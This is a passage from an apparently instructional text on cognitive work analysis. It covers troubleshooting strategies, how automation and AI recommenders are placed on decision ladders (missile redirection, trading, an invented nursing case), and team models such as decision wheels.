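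**Hypothesis and test** starts with a guess. The searcher works out how the guessed fault would affect the instrument readings, compares this with the real readings, and makes another guess if the two disagree. Predicting the effects takes a functional model, which for a cooling system might include how a pump's flow varies with pressure and how well the circuit transfers heat. Goodstein and colleagues expected operators to try the most probable guess first, perhaps because of a few typical signs, although it is safer to start with the most dangerous possibility. They preferred to help operators test the likely guesses quickly rather than have a computer force the safer order on them. All the relevant readings would be in one place, so that operators would not accept a guess on the basis of a few confirming signs.

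The strategies make different demands:

| Strategy | Observations | Memory | Knowledge of the system | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topographic search | Many, at chosen points | The parts already cleared | Layout and normal values | Grows with the number of tests |
| Pattern recognition | Several signs seen together | A large store of past faults, but little to keep in mind | Experience of the fault, with no need to know its mechanism | Seconds |
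| Decision table | The signs in the table | Little, if the table is on paper | How to read the signs; someone else has analysed the faults | Short, if the fault is listed |
| Hypothesis and test | A few, chosen to test the guess | The guess and all its predicted effects | How the parts affect one another | Short after a good guess, long after several bad ones |

People also combine strategies. For example, a technician can take a first hypothesis from a half-recognised pattern, or go back to following the signal when their guesses keep failing.

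### The repairers at Risø

Much of the early evidence for these strategies came from technicians who repaired electronics. Rasmussen studied them with Aage Jensen, who headed the maintenance group. Rasmussen reported on the first 30 cases in 1969, and the two published their detailed analysis in 1974. The technicians were known as efficient troubleshooters. For each instrument, Rasmussen chose people who were qualified to use it but did not specialise in repairing it. They worked on oscilloscopes, television receivers and multichannel analysers, which sort and count electrical pulses. Like industrial plants, these instruments are made of subsystems that work together, and some of their faults show on a screen. The technicians thought aloud while a tape recorder ran.

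The tapes showed that the technicians worked more methodically than watching their hands would suggest. With a little reasoning, they could have used features on some instruments' screens to identify both the fault and a special procedure for finding it. They mentioned these features on the tape, but probably used them only to decide which subsystem to look at. After that, they normally ignored the instrument's first response. They first tried what experience suggested, such as replacing the vacuum tubes, then compared voltages and waveforms with normal ones. They seldom reasoned from the physics of the circuit.

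Goodstein and colleagues called the first step a functional search, because the function that has failed indicates which subsystem to examine. For example, if a television set has sound but no picture, the technician doesn't need to check the loudspeaker. The technician then does a topographic search along the main flow paths inside the subsystem.

The technicians therefore changed strategy when they reached the subsystem, as well as when measurement was unpleasant or risky. But even in cases that Rasmussen had set up with an obvious shortcut, they found the fault by their standard routine. Rasmussen later attributed this to habit, since moving from one familiar routine to the next took the least effort. But the routine may also have been a reasonable choice, because another measurement in a workshop takes little effort, while a clever inference takes more and may be wrong.

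Rasmussen called his conclusions from the first 30 cases very premature, and the technicians he studied were a small, capable group. Technicians, plant operators and doctors also diagnose for different purposes; a doctor, for example, needs grounds for a treatment. Rasmussen (1991) later suggested a typology of diagnosis across such fields in *Diagnostic reasoning in action*. The study is stronger evidence that skilled people use several strategies for the same job than it is for how often people elsewhere use each one.

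People can also learn a strategy deliberately. *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training* describes a course for novice technicians that combined a general troubleshooting method with a breakdown of the equipment into functions at several levels. Technicians who took it solved twice as many malfunctions. Because the course taught both together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

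### One fault in a chain of 16 modules

Suppose a signal passes through 16 modules in a row and comes out distorted because one of them, module 11, is faulty. The signal is good before module 11 and bad everywhere after it. A technician can test the output of any module.

The simplest topographic search tests the modules in order. The technician finds good outputs at modules 1 to 10 and a bad one at module 11, so the search takes 11 tests. The worst case is 15 tests, because if the first 15 outputs are good, the fault must be in module 16. If every module is equally likely to fail, the average is about 8.4 tests.

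Halving the chain is also a topographic search and uses the same diagram, but it has a different rule for choosing where to measure:

1. The output of module 8 is good, so the fault is in modules 9 to 16.
2. The output of module 12 is bad, so it is in modules 9 to 12.
3. The output of module 10 is good, so it is in module 11 or 12.
4. The output of module 11 is bad, so module 11 is faulty.

Each test halves the number of suspects, so four tests reduce 16 suspects to 1. For a chain of *N* modules, halving takes log₂ *N* tests, rounded up, while testing in order takes up to *N* − 1. With 1,000 modules, halving takes 10 tests and testing in order takes up to 999.

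Halving works this well only under the example's assumptions. If a feedback loop carries the distorted signal back to an earlier module, a technician can no longer infer from a bad reading that the fault lies upstream. Halving is also not always the quickest method when some modules fail more often than others. If module 3 accounts for half of all faults, a technician can start by swapping it for a spare and checking the final output. This approach will take about three tests on average, counting the swap as one. The repairers' habit of replacing vacuum tubes first could make sense for the same reason.

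Pattern recognition may let a technician who has seen module 11 fail before name the module as soon as she sees the ripple it puts on the output. She has no pattern to match for a fault she has never seen. If she notices this, she has lost only a moment and can start halving. But if the new fault also produces a ripple, she may mistake it for a module 11 failure and replace that module unnecessarily.

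A decision table would need at least four yes-or-no signs to tell 16 modules apart, since four signs give 16 combinations and each module would have to produce a different one. With hypothesis and test, the technician might suspect module 11 because it runs hot, predict a ripple on the output and a low supply current, and check both. A good guess could save her most of the work, but a series of bad ones could take longer than testing the modules in order.

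All these methods can end with the same entry on the ladder, "module 11 is faulty", but they differ in what the technician knows before she gets there. If someone interrupts the halving after two tests, she can tell a colleague that the fault is in modules 9 to 12, whereas an interrupted attempt at recognition gives her no partial result to pass on.

### Looking beyond the observed strategies

Strategies observed in existing work give a designer little guidance for new work, so two later methods try to generate possible strategies. *A formative approach to the strategies analysis phase of cognitive work analysis* (Hassall and Sanderson, 2014) starts from general categories of strategy, such as avoiding the task, copying somebody else, following a procedure and reasoning analytically. The analyst asks what each would look like in the work at hand and what circumstances would lead people to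 use it. For the 16 modules, avoidance might mean replacing the whole chain, which repairs the equipment without finding the fault. An analyst who thinks only about diagnosis could easily miss this option.

*A structured approach to the strategies analysis phase of cognitive work analysis* (Cornelissen, Salmon and colleagues, 2013) builds on the first phase instead. Its diagram adds verbs and criteria to the equipment, functions and purposes in the work domain model, and analysts trace paths through it to find possible courses of action. Both methods make the search for strategies more systematic, but analysts still need to observe the work, because the methods can identify possible strategies that nobody uses.

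### When a person and a classifier use different strategies

Suppose that the workshop now has a trained classifier, a program that has learned from recordings of past faults to name the faulty module. It receives two seconds of the distorted output signal. Its map has little in common with the technician's:

| | Technician halving the chain | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting information | The final output is bad | A recording of the final output |
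| In between | The fault is in modules 9 to 16, then 9 to 12, then 11 or 12 | Numbers computed from the recording, then a score for each module |
| Result | Module 11 is faulty | Module 11 is faulty |

If a colleague did the halving, the technician could check the work partway through. She might notice the probe was loose when he tested module 12, and reject everything that followed from that reading. The classifier's intermediate numbers do not correspond to any group of modules, so she has nothing to check midway. She can see that it answered module 11, but not which step went wrong. The two strategies are mismatched because they share no intermediate results, even though they reach the same state of knowledge.

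This is an inference from comparing the two maps. The study of the repairers could not test it because the workshop had no such classifiers. An experiment with people who use a classifier would be needed to find out whether the mismatch makes them accept more wrong answers. Rasmussen gave an early warning about a similar mismatch between people. He noticed that the engineers who developed instruments had to reason carefully from all the available information, while the technicians mostly compared readings with normal ones, and he advised engineers not to design displays around their own way of thinking.

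Goodstein and colleagues preferred support over automatic diagnosis for a different reason. A serious failure can combine several causes, including mistakes from earlier repairs. They expected a program that covered all the combinations to be expensive and often too conservative, and one that left some out to be misleading or trivial. Training on recordings avoids some of the work of analysing every fault by hand, but combinations missing from the recordings remain a problem. They also suggested letting operators store abnormal sets of readings and label each with its cause once they had found it. The stored cases would resemble a classifier's training data, but an operator could call up an old case, see its readings beside the current ones and judge how similar they were.

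In this example, the technician can check the classifier's answer even though they share no intermediate result. She measures the outputs of modules 10 and 11, and if module 10's output is good and module 11's is bad, module 11 is faulty. This takes two tests instead of four and works however the classifier reached its answer. Checking is harder when the suspect part is inside a sealed reactor circuit or a patient's abdomen.

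## How is an AI system placed on a decision ladder?

An analyst can add a machine to a decision ladder by drawing the steps it spares the person or the steps it carries out itself, which are not always the same. Cummings and Guerlain draw the machine as a shortcut on the ladder, Mazaeva and Bisantz draw separate diagrams for it, and Li and Burns shade the boxes it is responsible for. The missile and trading programs in these cases use rules that people specified, so an analyst needs to check some of the assumptions behind the diagrams before applying them to a trained model.

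### Automation as a shunt

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that the US Navy fires at land targets up to about 1,000 miles away. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, analysed the job of redirecting a new version of it in flight. If a hidden anti-aircraft launcher revealed itself by starting to transmit, a controller would have to choose which missile to divert to it. A single strike could involve 128 missiles. Nobody did this job yet, so there were no experts to interview or habits to observe.

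Their ladder starts with the new target. Someone or something has to observe how the missiles and targets are currently paired, identify the missiles that could be redirected, predict the result of redirecting each one, and evaluate the options. The right leg covers defining the solution, planning the procedure and sending the commands.

If a higher authority ordered the use of a particular missile, the controller could skip much of this and go straight from identification to defining the solution, because somebody else had already compared the missiles. A computer that recommends a missile lets the controller take much the same path. Cummings and Guerlain therefore draw automation as a shunt, their word for any shortcut on the ladder. They label each shunt with a level from the ten-point scale and look at which states of knowledge it bypasses.

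They give the search for candidates at least level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the person. Here the computer only produces a list, and no missile changes course. The search applies fixed rules, such as whether a missile has enough fuel and the right warhead, and applying them by hand to 128 missiles would overwhelm a controller. They also argue that automating the search loses no state of knowledge that a later step needs, because the controller still sees every candidate.

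That argument depends on the computer's data being right. On the display they designed, an empty cell means that a missile cannot go to that target, but it does not show why. If the fuel figure were out of date, a usable missile would be missing from the list and the controller would have no reason to suspect an error.

The final choice is less suitable for automation because there is no fixed rule for which missile is best. An intelligence agency may expect another target to appear soon, which would be a reason to hold back a certain missile. Another missile may be losing its communications. The controller may know these things when the algorithm cannot take them into account. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that automation at level 6 or higher would not suit this part of the decision, and marked the top of the ladder for levels 1 and 2.

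Following the ladder in order shows what the controller would have under three arrangements:

| State of knowledge | Level 7 search, level 1 choice | Level 4 recommendation | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a new target | Controller has it | Controller has it | Inside the computer |
| Which missiles could go there | Computer works it out and displays it | Bypassed, unless the display still lists them | Inside the computer |
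| The likely outcome of redirecting each one | Controller works it out | Bypassed | Inside the computer |
| The trade-offs between targets and missiles | Controller works them out | Bypassed | Inside the computer |
| How the plan compares with the goal of the strike | Controller works it out | Bypassed | Inside the computer |
| Which missile to redirect | Controller decides | Computer suggests, controller decides | Inside the computer |

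At level 4, the controller keeps the authority to decide but can accept the suggestion without knowing the likely outcome, the trade-offs or how the plan fits the strike, though she could work these out if she had time. At level 10, the shunt runs along the bottom of the ladder from the new target to the redirected missile. Nobody can add the intelligence report, even if someone in the building has read it.

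A designer has to specify what appears on the screen as well as the level, because the level number alone can be ambiguous. Cummings and Guerlain give "the best 3 missiles" as an example of their level 4 shunt, although their scale defines level 4 as one suggestion and a short list as level 3. The difference matters on the ladder because a controller shown three missiles has a reason to compare them, whereas she can simply accept a single suggestion.

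They also assume that the computer's algorithm follows the steps on the ladder even when the controller does not. This is plausible for a program whose engineers chose which factors it weighs, but a trained model need not follow those steps. The same shunt would then represent knowledge that is in the machine in one system but nowhere in another.

After trying out recommendations on students, Cummings and Guerlain chose level 7 for the search and level 1 for the choice in their next prototype. They planned to reconsider recommendations once they had seen how people made the decision.

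### A camera with separate models

A shunt gives little information about the machine responsible for it. Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007), in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, addressed this using the more familiar example of an automatic camera. They began with work domain analysis, the first of the five phases, which uses a diagram called the abstraction hierarchy. This usually has five levels, from purposes at the top to physical parts at the bottom, with links showing which parts serve which purposes. Mazaeva and Bisantz treated the camera and its automated components as separate systems, each with its own hierarchy.

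The hierarchy of the automation showed which subsystems and components the camera used for control and how these supported its functions and purposes. The ladder analysis showed how the photographer's actions alternated with the automated ones during a task. *Modeling Automation With Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Human-Automation Coordination* (Li and Burns, 2017) describes this analysis as a set of linked ladders, one each for the designer, the photographer and the automation.

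An example from outside the camera study may make the difference clearer. A photographer takes a portrait in front of a bright window, and the face comes out dark. A ladder would show that the camera set the exposure after she framed the picture, and that she could have checked the setting before pressing the button. It would not explain the setting, because it leaves out that the exposure control relies on a light sensor, which measured light from the window as well as the face. The hierarchy includes this information but not the order of events.

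Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that a designer needs the information from the hierarchy to support the user, and would not normally get it from a control task analysis alone. They compared two analyses of one product and found that the diagrams contain different information. An experiment would be needed to show that photographers do better with displays based on both.

Separate models make most sense when the automation is already settled. Li and Burns recommend them for existing products and for work in which people have to diagnose or repair the automation itself. The drawback is that the models describe only one way of dividing the task between person and machine. If the photographer switches from automatic to manual exposure, part of the task moves from the camera's ladder to hers, and the analyst has to redraw both.

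### One ladder with two layers

Li and Burns draw one base ladder for the task and then add a layer that shows who does what. They shade the boxes for the machine's activities and leave the person's boxes white. When the degree of automation changes, only the shading has to change, because the task stays the same.

They also divide the ladder into four regions, one for each stage of automation. Activation and observing belong to the stage of acquiring information, and identifying belongs to the stage of analysing it. The top of the ladder, which they call interpreting and evaluating, is the choosing stage. The right leg, from defining the task to executing it, is the acting stage. An analyst can see from the position of the shading which stages the machine is involved in.

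The low-automation case is basket trading, in which a trader buys or sells many financial products at once in fixed proportions. The orders have to go through together, or price changes would upset the proportions. The trader starts on the right leg, already knowing the portfolio she wants. She sets the criteria for a shortlist, checks the legal limits on how much she may hold and downloads past market data. A program then sorts the data and generates a basket of orders. She considers the basket before submitting it, and her broker's software sends the orders to the market. This happens only a few times a day.

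The high-automation case is a hypothetical trend-following system. The program receives prices continuously and calculates a share's average price over the last 50 days and the last 200. It buys when the 50-day average rises above the 200-day average and another index suggests that the share has been oversold. It then places ten rounds of orders, each for a random quantity between 400 and 800 shares, and can begin again without anyone restarting it. The program runs whether or not the trader watches. She can stop it but can't change its buying rule while it runs.

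Li and Burns drew each system twice, once for routine operation and once for trouble. In basket trading, trouble might mean that the market cannot fill one of the orders. In trend following, it might be a bug, a political event or a lack of buyers and sellers. Their ladders divide the activities as follows:

| Activity | Basket trading, routine | Basket trading, trouble | Trend following, routine | Trend following, trouble |
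|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Trader | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Observing | Machine | Trader | Trader, if she wishes | Trader |
| Identifying | Machine | Trader | Machine | Trader |
| Interpreting and evaluating | Trader | Trader | Machine | Trader |
| Defining the task | Trader | Trader | Machine | Trader |
| Planning the procedure | Trader | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Executing | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

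The two columns for trouble are identical because, once something goes wrong, the trader has to do everything from observing to defining the task, whichever system she uses. The systems differ in how much of this she was doing just before. The basket trader takes over observing and identifying, but she was already choosing the trades and knows why she wanted them. The trend-following trader may not have been watching at all, and she also has to take over making the choice and defining the task.

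The trader's problem is also likely to be harder. Li and Burns point out that a highly automated system probably handles small fluctuations by itself, which leaves her with the complicated cases. The system can also act too fast for her to interrupt easily. Before deciding anything, she may have to find out whether the market has already processed an order that the program placed. The shading shows none of this because it has no scale for time and no mark for what a person has missed. Comparing the routine ladder with the one for trouble does at least show which activities move between the program and the trader.

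For simplicity, they assigned each function to either the trader or the machine and left out shared functions, although they say an analyst could add them. They describe acquiring information in basket trading as partly automated, because the trader downloads the data and the program organises it. The ladder can show this split because activation and observing are separate boxes. But the omission affects their own cases when both parties work on the same box, as when a trader corrects a program's ranking of shares, because the whole box has to be shaded for one of them.

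*Integrated System Design* (2016), a paper on designing workplaces that can adapt, objects more broadly to dividing up work in this way. It endorses the view that the main question is how to support the interaction people need to make use of a machine, and that deciding who or what performs each function is secondary. A fixed allocation also covers only the events its designers anticipated. Drawing a second ladder for trouble helps, but only with trouble the analyst has thought of.

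The trading ladders are based on limited evidence. Li and Burns could not directly observe professional traders at work because the financial industry is secretive. They relied instead on published descriptions, time spent observing at a trading software company and discussions with traders on its staff. The ladders therefore demonstrate the notation better than they describe how traders behave.

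Later researchers have mainly used the general idea of layers. Zhang and Lintern (2024), in *Work domain modeling of human-automation interaction for in-vehicle automation*, modelled a car with a human driver, then added partial and high automation in turn. They checked the result against official accident reports and found subtle ways that human and technical functions depended on one another. But they layered a work domain model, not a decision ladder, so their study only indirectly supports layering a ladder.

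### The nurse at 2 a.m., with AI

The nurse whose ladder appeared earlier is looking after a man with a pulse of 112, a temperature of 38.6 °C and a blood pressure of 102/60. No ward rule requires her to call the doctor. Suppose the ward has one of two AI systems. The case and both systems are invented.

The flagging system checks the readings she enters and turns abnormal ones red. These are a pulse above 100, a temperature above 38 °C and a systolic pressure below 100. Two of the man's readings turn red. His systolic pressure of 102 does not, even though it has fallen from 128 over the past eight hours, because the system checks each reading on its own.

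The recommending system is a model trained on past patients' records. It uses the readings since 6 p.m., the man's age and his operation to estimate a 31 per cent chance that he will need intensive care within 12 hours. The hospital has set the threshold for a recommendation at 20 per cent, so the screen shows "Call the doctor now". It does not show the estimate or the threshold.

Real early warning scores often combine the two functions. For *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals that use such a score. The software turns one set of vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. If the score is high enough, the nurse must examine the patient and, depending on the level, notify the doctor. In Rasmussen and Goodstein's terms, this requirement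 is closer to an instruction than to advice. *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* (2026) describes such scores as meant to assist clinical judgement without replacing it.

An analyst can draw the flagging system as a **shunt**, which barely changes the shape of the nurse's ladder. The system draws her attention to two readings but bypasses no later state, so she still has to work out what is wrong with the man and whether to call. In Cummings and Guerlain's notation, the check could go at level 7, since the system makes it automatically and reports the result to her. The diagram does not show that the white figure for blood pressure may look reassuring next to the two red ones.

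The recommending system adds a level 4 shunt from observing to the task of getting the doctor to the bedside, bypassing the system state, the options, the chosen goal and the target state. The experienced nurse who took three readings and picked up the phone followed the same path. The diagram does not distinguish between the nurse and the system, but a colleague can ask the nurse what she noticed, and she may mention things that no chart records.

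Both systems lack information that might change what she should do. The recommending system does not receive transfusion records, so if the man were reacting to a blood transfusion, its advice to call the doctor would be correct but incomplete. The transfusion plays the same role in her decision as the intelligence report does in the missile controller's. The nurses and doctors whom Blythe and colleagues interviewed gave everyday examples of missing context, including a patient's other illnesses, medicines and usual readings. Some patients always have low oxygen levels because of chronic lung disease, and low blood pressure can be expected for several hours while treatment for septic shock takes effect.

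**As a second layer.** With Li and Burns's notation, the analyst shades the activities that the machine carries out:

| Activity | Flagging system | Recommending system |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Machine | Machine |
| Observing | Nurse | Nurse |
| Identifying | Nurse | Machine |
| Predicting and evaluating | Nurse | Machine |
| Defining the task | Nurse | Machine |
| Planning the procedure | Nurse | Nurse |
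| Executing | Nurse | Nurse |

This makes the difference between the two systems obvious, but several of the entries are questionable. Assigning activation to the machine ignores that the nurse may have been worried as soon as she counted the pulse. Listing observing as the nurse's activity ignores the system's use of the earlier readings. A category for shared activities would solve both problems.

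It is harder to decide whether to shade the box for identifying. The nurse identifies a probable infection, while the system produces a 31 per cent risk of intensive care, which could be needed because of an infection, bleeding or something else. Shading the box suggests that the system has diagnosed the man, when its figure may only reflect that patients with similar records often got worse. A smaller difficulty is that defining the task is in the region for acting, so a system that only displays advice appears to automate part of the action.

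**Who knows what.** Neither notation shows whether one party can see what the other has to go on. A table can record this for each state of knowledge. Here "passes back" means that something goes from the nurse to the system, and the entries for the flagging system are simple:

| State of knowledge | Who has it | On what evidence | Can the other party inspect it? | What passes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
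| Alert | Both | The pulse and temperature are over their limits | Yes, she can compare the red figures with the limits | Her acknowledgement of the flags |
| Information | Both, but the nurse has more | System: the readings she entered. Nurse: those, the earlier readings and the dry dressing | She can see its data; it receives nothing about the dressing | The readings |
| System state | Nurse | The changes since 6 p.m. and the causes she has learned | No | Nothing |
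| Options, chosen goal and target state | Nurse | Her projection to 6 a.m. and the doctor's other work | No | Nothing |
| Task and procedure | Nurse | Her decision and the ward's routine for calls | No | Nothing |

Most of the knowledge here stays with the nurse. If the system fails to flag anything, she still has the readings and can continue by herself, provided that she looks at them. The recommending system produces a more complicated table:

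| State of knowledge | Who has it | On what evidence | Can the other party inspect it? | What passes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Both | Nurse: the pulse. System: all the data it receives | She sees that it has responded, but not to what | The readings |
| Information | Both, with different contents | Nurse: the readings and the dressing. System: the readings, his age and the operation | She can open the same records; it receives nothing about the dressing | The readings |
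| System state | System: a 31 per cent risk. Nurse: a probable infection, if she has thought about it | System: patterns in past patients' records. Nurse: the causes she has learned | No, in either direction | Nothing |
| Options | Nurse, if she works them out; the system has only "call" and "no call" | Her projection to 6 a.m. | She can infer the system's two options; it has no record of hers | Nothing |
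| Chosen goal | The hospital, through the threshold; the nurse may have her own | The hospital's view of missed cases and needless calls | No, because the screen leaves out the threshold | Nothing |
| Target state | Nurse, if she sets a deadline | How fast the man is getting worse and how busy the doctor is | No | Nothing |
| Task | Both | System: the estimate is above the threshold. Nurse: the recommendation, her own judgement or both | She sees the recommendation, but not its grounds | Her acceptance or dismissal |
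| Procedure | Nurse | The ward's routine for calls | No | Nothing |

The row for the chosen goal is easy to overlook because the judgement about goals is already in the threshold, and nobody on the ward made it that night. If the estimates are accurate, one in five of the patients exactly at a 20 per cent threshold will need intensive care, so the hospital accepts four calls for patients who will not need it in order to catch one who will. A nurse who weighs the doctor's time differently is disagreeing with a decision that a committee may have made a year earlier, and she cannot tell this from the screen.

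The row for the system state matters when the doctor answers the phone and asks what is wrong. A nurse who has identified the patient's state herself can describe a probable infection and three worsening trends, while a nurse who has followed the shunt can only report that the AI system recommended a call. The doctors interviewed by Blythe and colleagues gave more weight to a nurse's concern than to the model's output. Both doctors and nurses wanted the context to accompany the score when someone escalated a case to a more senior colleague.

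A score can also help in that conversation. Some interviewees said that it confirmed their suspicions and gave them a way to frame a call, which could help a nurse who expects criticism for disturbing the doctor. They also mentioned a risk of tunnel vision. Blythe and colleagues recommended that clinicians be able to see how a model works, and that the model not suggest a diagnosis before anyone has examined the patient. In the invented ward, the model would show its estimate and the readings that contributed most to it, but leave it to the nurse to suggest an infection.

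The interviews also suggest that one display may not suit everyone. Doctors found the scores arbitrary and preferred the probability of a particular event. Nurses were less interested in probabilities and wanted advice on how to respond to each score. The researchers suggest this difference may reflect the two roles, because nurses receive the alerts and doctors respond to them. On a decision ladder, the advice nurses wanted is a task, and the probability doctors wanted is closer to a system state.

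### Passing the nurse's knowledge back

The last column of both tables is mostly empty. The systems receive little besides the readings, so the nurse's conclusions do not reach them. Hospitals usually deal with this by giving her another route to the doctor. According to *Exploring Ward Registered Nurses' Emotional Responses When Caring for Clinically Deteriorating Patients* (2026), staff should escalate care when a score reaches its threshold or when they are concerned about a patient despite a low score. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) report in *When Nurses Worry* that early warning tools often include a nurse's worry as a criterion, for cases where other signs do not indicate deterioration.

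This route bypasses the model, so the doctor hears about the nurse's worry but the risk estimate does not change, and the next nurse may see a low score and be reassured. A designer could instead feed the nurse's knowledge into the model. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) describe a trial of an early warning system based on nurses' documentation in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. With such a system on the invented ward, a note that the man "doesn't look right" could raise his estimated risk even if his readings stayed the same.

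In that case, the table entry under "on what evidence" would also have to include the nurse's note, and the screen would have to show her that the system had used it. Otherwise, she might take a recommendation to call the doctor as independent support for her suspicion when her own note had pushed the estimate over the threshold.

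## How are several people and AI systems modelled together?

The diagrams so far show one person and one machine. On the invented ward, though, the doctor who takes the nurse's call also has a decision to make, and the nurse on the next shift will work from whatever the two of them leave behind. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues that most models of people and automation cover only a single pair. The ten-point scale, for example, covers one person and one machine doing one task. Newer research lets tasks move between person and machine as conditions change, but most of its studies still concern pairs, such as a driver and an automated car.

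A model of one planner and one program leaves out other people, such as a commander, who can affect whether the program is useful. The paper cites a study of military transport scheduling in which the options a program generated were usually obsolete because circumstances had changed, including the commander's priorities. When people could adjust the program's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider set of solutions than they might have alone.

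### Dispatchers, drivers and software

The paper's hypothetical ambulance service shows how decisions by several people and a program affect one another. As described earlier, a dispatcher sends a second, closer crew to a heart attack. In the full example, the program has picked that crew for a patient with a fractured leg, who is left without an ambulance until somebody assigns another. The program may go on treating that patient as covered if it does not receive the dispatcher's change.

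Then a major incident injures hundreds of people, many with unfamiliar chemical burns. Dispatchers across the region consult medical staff and start directing particular crews and supplies to the burns victims. The machine keeps allocating ambulances to ordinary calls by its standard criteria, but it has to work around the dispatchers' choices. The dispatchers also consider its allocations when deciding what they can spare.

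Route planning involves even more people. A program gives a driver the fastest route, a dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road, and the driver finds a way round it that neither of them had suggested. The last column of this table is an inference from the example:

| Event | What somebody now knows | Who may still not know it |
|---|---|---|
| The program calculates the fastest route | The route | |
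| The dispatcher overhears that a road is blocked | The blockage | The driver and the program |
| The dispatcher radios the driver and suggests a detour | The blockage and the detour | The program |
| The driver sees that the ambulance can get past by crossing a golf course, and does so | A better way round | The dispatcher and the program |
| The program detects the new direction of travel and sends new directions | The new route | The dispatcher |

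The program responds to the driver's turn but doesn't receive the reason for it, so it could send the next ambulance down the same blocked road. A diagram of only the driver and the program would show a successful correction and give the analyst no reason to ask about the next ambulance.

The paper recommends working out who could do each part of the work, and ruling out people or machines only where a constraint excludes them. This is done in the fourth phase of cognitive work analysis, using a diagram that shows the possible ways of organising the work. Analysts can define actors by their location as well as their job. For example, the driver can judge the golf course because they are beside it, and a dispatcher who went to the scene could do the same. The way work is organised emerges from what people and machines do at the time, unlike in automation that switches tasks between them under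 conditions a designer set in advance.

The evidence for such flexibility comes from human teams. On US Navy aircraft carriers, for instance, researchers saw a rigid hierarchy give way to informal arrangements without anyone planning the change. Machines may not adapt to each other's work in the same way. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that cognitive work analysis can be used to design human-AI systems that reorganise themselves, and that analysing a whole organisation may take too much effort to be practical.

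### The decision wheel

A single decision ladder can include work by several people, but it doesn't show which of them did what. Rasmussen and his colleagues sometimes chained ladders together, one for each party. These chains become hard to read as the team grows. In *Reinventing the wheel* (2010), Maryam Ashoori and Catherine Burns extended the decision ladder to teams and introduced a different layout.

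A decision wheel is a circle cut into slices. Each slice belongs to one member of the team and contains that person's ladder, and each team has its own wheel. Lines between ladders show where one person's work affects another's. According to Burns (2013), in *Cognitive Work Analysis: New Dimensions*, the layout tends to bring the evaluation steps together at the centre, which makes it easier to see who takes part in the more complex decisions.

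The wheel also distinguishes synchronous work, which people do at the same time, from asynchronous work, which they do at different times. Two nurses who examine a baby together both have to be free at that moment. If one nurse examines the baby and a doctor reads the results an hour later, they don't have to meet, but the nurse has to leave a record that the doctor can find and understand. A designer would support the joint examination with a display that both nurses can see, and the separate work with a good form for recording the results.

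#### Caesarean sections in a birthing unit

Ashoori and Burns's approach was tried in the birthing unit of a 1,000-bed hospital. Observers spent 31 hours there and followed patients from admission until they had recovered and left the unit. The analysis focused on caesarean sections because these need close coordination. Anaesthetic, nursing, paediatric and obstetric staff, some novices and some experts, form a team for an operation of 45 to 90 minutes and then separate.

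One task was checking the newborn baby. On an ordinary decision ladder, the baby's arrival is the alert. The staff take measurements and identify whether the baby is healthy. If so, they leap straight to the task of documenting the assessment, then plan and carry out the remaining steps. In an emergency, they can't make that leap, so they must work out what is wrong and compare the options under time pressure.

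The wheel divides the same check between the people who do it:

1. The paediatric team starts the initial observation.
2. The circulating nurses, who move around the operating theatre, help with the assessment. They share the observing between them and plan the order of the steps.
3. One of these nurses gives the paediatrician the information that the paediatrician asked for.
4. The paediatric team decides whether the baby needs special care.

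The ladder shows that observation comes before the judgement about the baby's health. The wheel shows that part of this judgement depends on a report from one particular nurse. If somebody calls her away, the paediatrician may have to wait for information that the nurse already has. An analyst can also ask how the decision about special care gets back to the nurses, who may have to prepare for it.

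While the wheel shows how people interact on one task, the contextual activity template, the grid of situations and functions described earlier, shows how each person's tasks compete. In the trial, the analysts added the people involved in each function to the grid. While the paediatric team and the circulating nurses assess the baby, the obstetric team, the anaesthetist and the scrub nurse are still operating on the mother. Somebody who planned support for the newborn check alone could easily overlook that half the team is busy.

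The team's structure also changes in an emergency, when coordination becomes tighter and runs through the leader of the emergency paediatric team. Burns gives a similar example from a mother-and-baby unit, where a paediatrician joins the usual staff, experts replace the mix of novices and experts, and the team gains full access to the hospital's resources. An analyst may therefore need one wheel for routine work and another for emergencies.

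Team members need to know some things about each other. Burns describes an obstetric resident, a doctor in specialist training, who has to find out why a patient has a headache. An experienced resident should know that a lumbar puncture can cause one. The resident also needs to know which colleague to consult and what information that colleague will need for a useful discussion. A decision ladder for diagnosing the headache would include the medical knowledge but could easily miss the knowledge about colleagues.

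In the trial, the team diagrams showed information about shared equipment, roles and communication that conventional diagrams did not. The analysts made this comparison themselves, and they were describing existing work without a particular design in mind. It is still unknown whether the diagrams lead to better tools or safer births. Ashoori's thesis, *Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Collaboration in Teamwork Environments*, drew on two weeks in a hospital's labour and delivery department and 15 weeks at an IBM software group, so the approach has had at least some use outside medicine.

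The birthing-unit wheels contain only people, but an analyst could give an AI system its own slice. For the ambulance service, the routing program would have a slice next to the dispatcher's, with a line connecting it to the driver's. A trained model might not follow the steps drawn in its slice, just as it might not follow those on a single ladder.

### The Joint Control Framework

The decision wheel shows whether two people have to act at the same time, but it has no time axis. Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework, published in 2020, has one. It plots what an operator perceives, decides and does on a chart called a Score. Time runs from left to right, as on a musical score, and the vertical axis has six levels of cognitive control. Like the levels of the abstraction hierarchy, these run from why somebody does something to how they do it.

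| Level | Question | Example from drone traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation is this? | Two delivery companies are getting in each other's way |
| 5. Effects | What should change? | Their drones should stop meeting over the delivery hubs |
| 4. Values | How much is acceptable, and what are the trade-offs? | The number of conflicts is high enough to justify stepping in |
| 3. Generic schemes | Which general plan would help? | A zone around each hub that only its own drones may enter |
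| 2. Implementation | How does the plan work here? | Moving the zone to the right place on the map |
| 1. Physical | Where are things, and what are the specific movements? | Steering one drone round an obstacle |

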